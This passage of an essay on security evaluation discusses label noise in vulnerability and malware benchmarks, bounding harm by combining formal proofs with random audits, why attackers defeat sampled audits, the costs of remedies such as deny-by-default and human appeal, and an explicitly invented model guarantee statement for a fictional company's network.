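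The corrected labels also depend on which flaws count. On 92 BigVul functions, the agents agreed with an earlier human study about as well as two human studies agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 in both comparisons. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agents confirmed a flaw in a function that the human reviewers had called secure. The reviewers had looked for the flaw that the patch was meant to fix, and either attributed it to another function or decided that the patch wasn't a security fix. The agents accepted any flaw they could trace to the function.

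Correcting labels doesn't always change a ranking. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. The models they compared on two of the image sets kept the same order after the corrections. But on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a small model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabeled examples rose by 6%. The larger models were better at reproducing the systematic mistakes in the labels.

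Security datasets can easily have that much noise. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, trained a well-known Android malware detector on labels from five different rules for counting antivirus votes, and tested it on apps that people had analyzed by hand. The detector looked promising enough to develop further when the threshold was four engines, but a researcher would have dismissed it when the threshold was half the engines. The scores also fluctuated between scans two weeks apart.

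Researchers can also raise scores without meaning to by leaving out doubtful cases. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) found that excluding grayware makes the task artificially easy. More than half of the grayware apps in that study later changed label, splitting almost evenly between harmless and malicious. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) scored variants of intrusion detectors against two lists of attack labels. One change made a detector slightly worse under both lists, but other results depended on the list.

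An evaluator who has two defensible sets of labels should therefore score every detector on both. A ranking that holds under both sets is fairly safe to use. If the ranking changes, the company has to decide which definition of an attack it wants before it can choose a detector.

### Adding an audit to a proof

A proof can replace testing for the part of a requirement that somebody has stated exactly, and people can then check samples to estimate how often the exact statement differs from what they wanted. Harm either comes with a violation of the specification or happens although the specification holds, so

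*P(harm) ≤ P(violation) + P(harm without a violation)*

Suppose Northfield Foods runs a private network with a verified control plane of the kind Ammann proposes. The specification is that one device can reach another only if the access policy permits it. Northfield counts any unauthorized connection as harm. To allow for hardware faults, engineers put the chance of violating the specification at one in a billion per connection. The proof can't show how often a connection is permitted but unauthorized, so Northfield picks 300 connections at random and asks the responsible managers whether they had agreed to each one. They had agreed to all 300.

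If a share p of all connections were unauthorized, the chance that all 300 sampled connections were authorized would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. A share above 1% would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so Northfield can state with 95% confidence that the share is at most about 1%. For other sample sizes with no unauthorized connections, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases. If the managers had objected to one of the 300 connections, the limit would be about 1.6%, and with six objections it would be about 3.9%.

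The combined bound is

*0.000000001 + 0.01 = 0.010000001*

Almost all of it comes from the audit. A better proof, with a bound of one in a trillion, would make no practical difference. Northfield would need about three billion random cases without a failure to lower the audit's bound to one in a billion. At five minutes per case, that is more than 100,000 years of work for one person.

Even the 1% limit depends on the managers' judgment. If they recognize only 80% of unauthorized connections, the limit rises to about 1.25%. With 10,000 connections a day, 100 could be unauthorized without exceeding a 1% limit.

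Northfield could use its time better by checking more of the risky connections, such as those to the payroll server at night. It then has to weight each checked connection to correct for the uneven sampling. If it is ten times as likely to pick a night connection as a daytime one, each night connection counts a tenth as much in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest, where the system uses a model's risk score to help choose which items to sample, but never to label them.

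### Why an attacker defeats the audit

The audit estimates how often permission and authorization differ in ordinary use. Suppose an administrator has mistakenly put the payroll server in the group "test machines", which every programmer may reach. Programmers have no reason to connect to the server, so only one connection in 10,000 is a programmer reaching it by accident. A random sample of 300 connections has about a 3% chance of including such a case. An intruder who has taken over a programmer's laptop and knows about the mistake can reach the server every time.

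The inequality still holds for the intruder's connections, but the second probability in it is now close to 100%, and the audit would not have revealed this. The proof, by contrast, covers every sequence of inputs, including those an attacker chooses, as long as its assumptions hold. The guarantee therefore combines a statement about all cases with an estimate about typical ones, and an attacker will look for cases that meet the specification but that no manager would have approved.

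Sampled error rates for detectors fail in the same way. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that machine learning normally assumes future data will resemble the training data, but networks keep changing and attackers try to avoid detection. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors of Windows malware on the same data, then tested them on programs collected five years later and on malware they had altered to avoid detection without changing what it does. The alterations ranged from a few bytes to several megabytes of added content. Most of the deep neural networks did well only on programs from the same period as the training data. Detectors that relied on features chosen by experts held up better on both the later programs and the altered malware.

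### What the remedies cost

A company can make such gaps harder to find or use, but most methods also block people who have done nothing wrong. The drawbacks below are for Northfield, which has 10,000 connections a day, one of them unauthorized.

A system that *denies by default* permits only what somebody has approved, so it refuses cases that nobody thought of. Simple lists can work well. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned detectors with a list of the program names and locations seen during training. On four datasets from a DARPA exercise, the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures. On the dataset with the most detailed records, however, a learned model was better at identifying the programs involved in an attack.

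However, a list doesn't stop attackers who use approved programs, as the BitLocker attackers did. It also blocks anything new and legitimate until somebody approves it. If 1% of Northfield's connections are new but legitimate, the list blocks 100 legitimate connections a day.

Northfield can also make its rules *conservative*, by forbidding more than it objects to so that doubtful cases are forbidden too. For example, it could ban all connections to sensitive servers outside office hours. If this blocks 80% of unauthorized connections and 5% of legitimate ones, it stops about 500 legitimate connections and 0.8 unauthorized ones a day, or about 625 legitimate connections for each unauthorized one. This may be worthwhile for a server that can shut down a factory but not for a shared calendar.

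In *adversarial testing*, testers look for the gaps directly by choosing cases as an attacker would. Ammann requires the testers in ARIA's program to supply material that lets others reproduce any successful attack. The program has set aside £2–3 million for this work. If skilled testers with full access to a design find nothing in a week, an attacker will probably need more skill or time than that, but the result can't be turned into a percentage. Northfield has to repeat the tests because its policy and staff keep changing. The testing itself blocks hardly anyone, but the fixes that follow often do. For example, if testers get a laptop enrolled by phoning the help desk, Northfield may require employees to enroll in person, and a new employee abroad then has to wait.

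*Human appeal* reduces the harm from the other measures by letting someone who was wrongly blocked ask a person to review the decision. At five minutes each, 500 appeals a day would take about 42 hours, or more than five full-time staff. Many people will give up instead of appealing, so the number of successful appeals understates the number of wrongful blocks. Attackers can appeal too, and may be good at posing as employees in a hurry. Appeals also can't be used to find unauthorized connections that got through, so they can't replace the random audit.

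Northfield knows its staff and machines, so denying by default with a quick appeal is the best choice for its private network. An online shop or an AI provider can't list its legitimate customers in advance, so it does better to keep conservative rules for the few actions that could do serious damage and to spend more on adversarial testing.

### A model statement of a guarantee

Ammann asks teams to state their threat model, their assumptions and everything the proof relies on, and rules out claims that are "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped". A buyer or auditor needs the same precision about the decisions that people made. An invented statement for Northfield's network could read:

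> **Northfield Foods private network: guarantee of December 1, 2026**
>
> *Theorem.* After any sequence of enrollments, key changes, policy changes and revocations, the configuration issued by version 2.3 of the control plane lets device d reach device e only if both are enrolled and the access policy permits d to reach e. Northfield has published the specification and the proof, which the Lean proof checker accepted on November 27.
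>
> *Assumptions.* WireGuard's encryption works, the hardware runs the software correctly, and the help desk has identified each user correctly. The theorem does not cover an offline device that has not received its latest configuration.
>
> *Threat model.* The attacker can read and alter the control plane's messages, try to enroll a device, and take over an enrolled one. An attacker who controls an enrolled device can reach everything the policy permits that device to reach. The threat model excludes tricking staff, tampering with software before delivery, mistakes in the policy, and reading keys from a chip's power use.
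>
> *Definitions and who set them.* "Permitted" means listed in access policy 31 (Maria Lund, head of IT, October 1). "Authorized" means that the manager responsible for the machine had agreed to this person's access for their current job (the board, October 5). "Harm" means any unauthorized connection, whether or not anyone copied data (the board, October 5). "Enrolled" means that the help desk has checked the user's photo ID in person and registered the device (Lund, November 23).
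>
> *Audit and disagreement.* On November 9, two auditors independently reviewed 300 connections drawn at random from the 310,000 made in October. They agreed that 294 were authorized and disagreed about six. The head of legal affairs ruled that five of the six were authorized and one was not. With 95% confidence, at most 1.6% of October's connections were unauthorized, or 3.9% if all six disputed connections count as unauthorized. These figures describe ordinary use and do not apply to an attacker.
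>
> *Attack test.* Harbor Audit had full access to the code and attacked the network from November 16 to 20. It found no violation of the theorem. At Northfield's request, it also tried methods outside the threat model, and reached the payroll server after persuading the help desk by phone to enroll a laptop. Northfield then changed its definition of "enrolled". The next test begins on February 8, 2027.
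>
> *Challenges.* Anyone the network blocks can appeal to the head of legal affairs, who did not write the policy and must answer within one working day. Any manager can challenge a permitted connection in the same way and get an answer within five days. Each answer gives reasons, and Lund changes the policy if the decision requires it. The board hears further appeals.
>
> *Expiry.* This statement lapses on March 1, 2027, or earlier if Northfield changes the control plane, the access policy or any of the four definitions.
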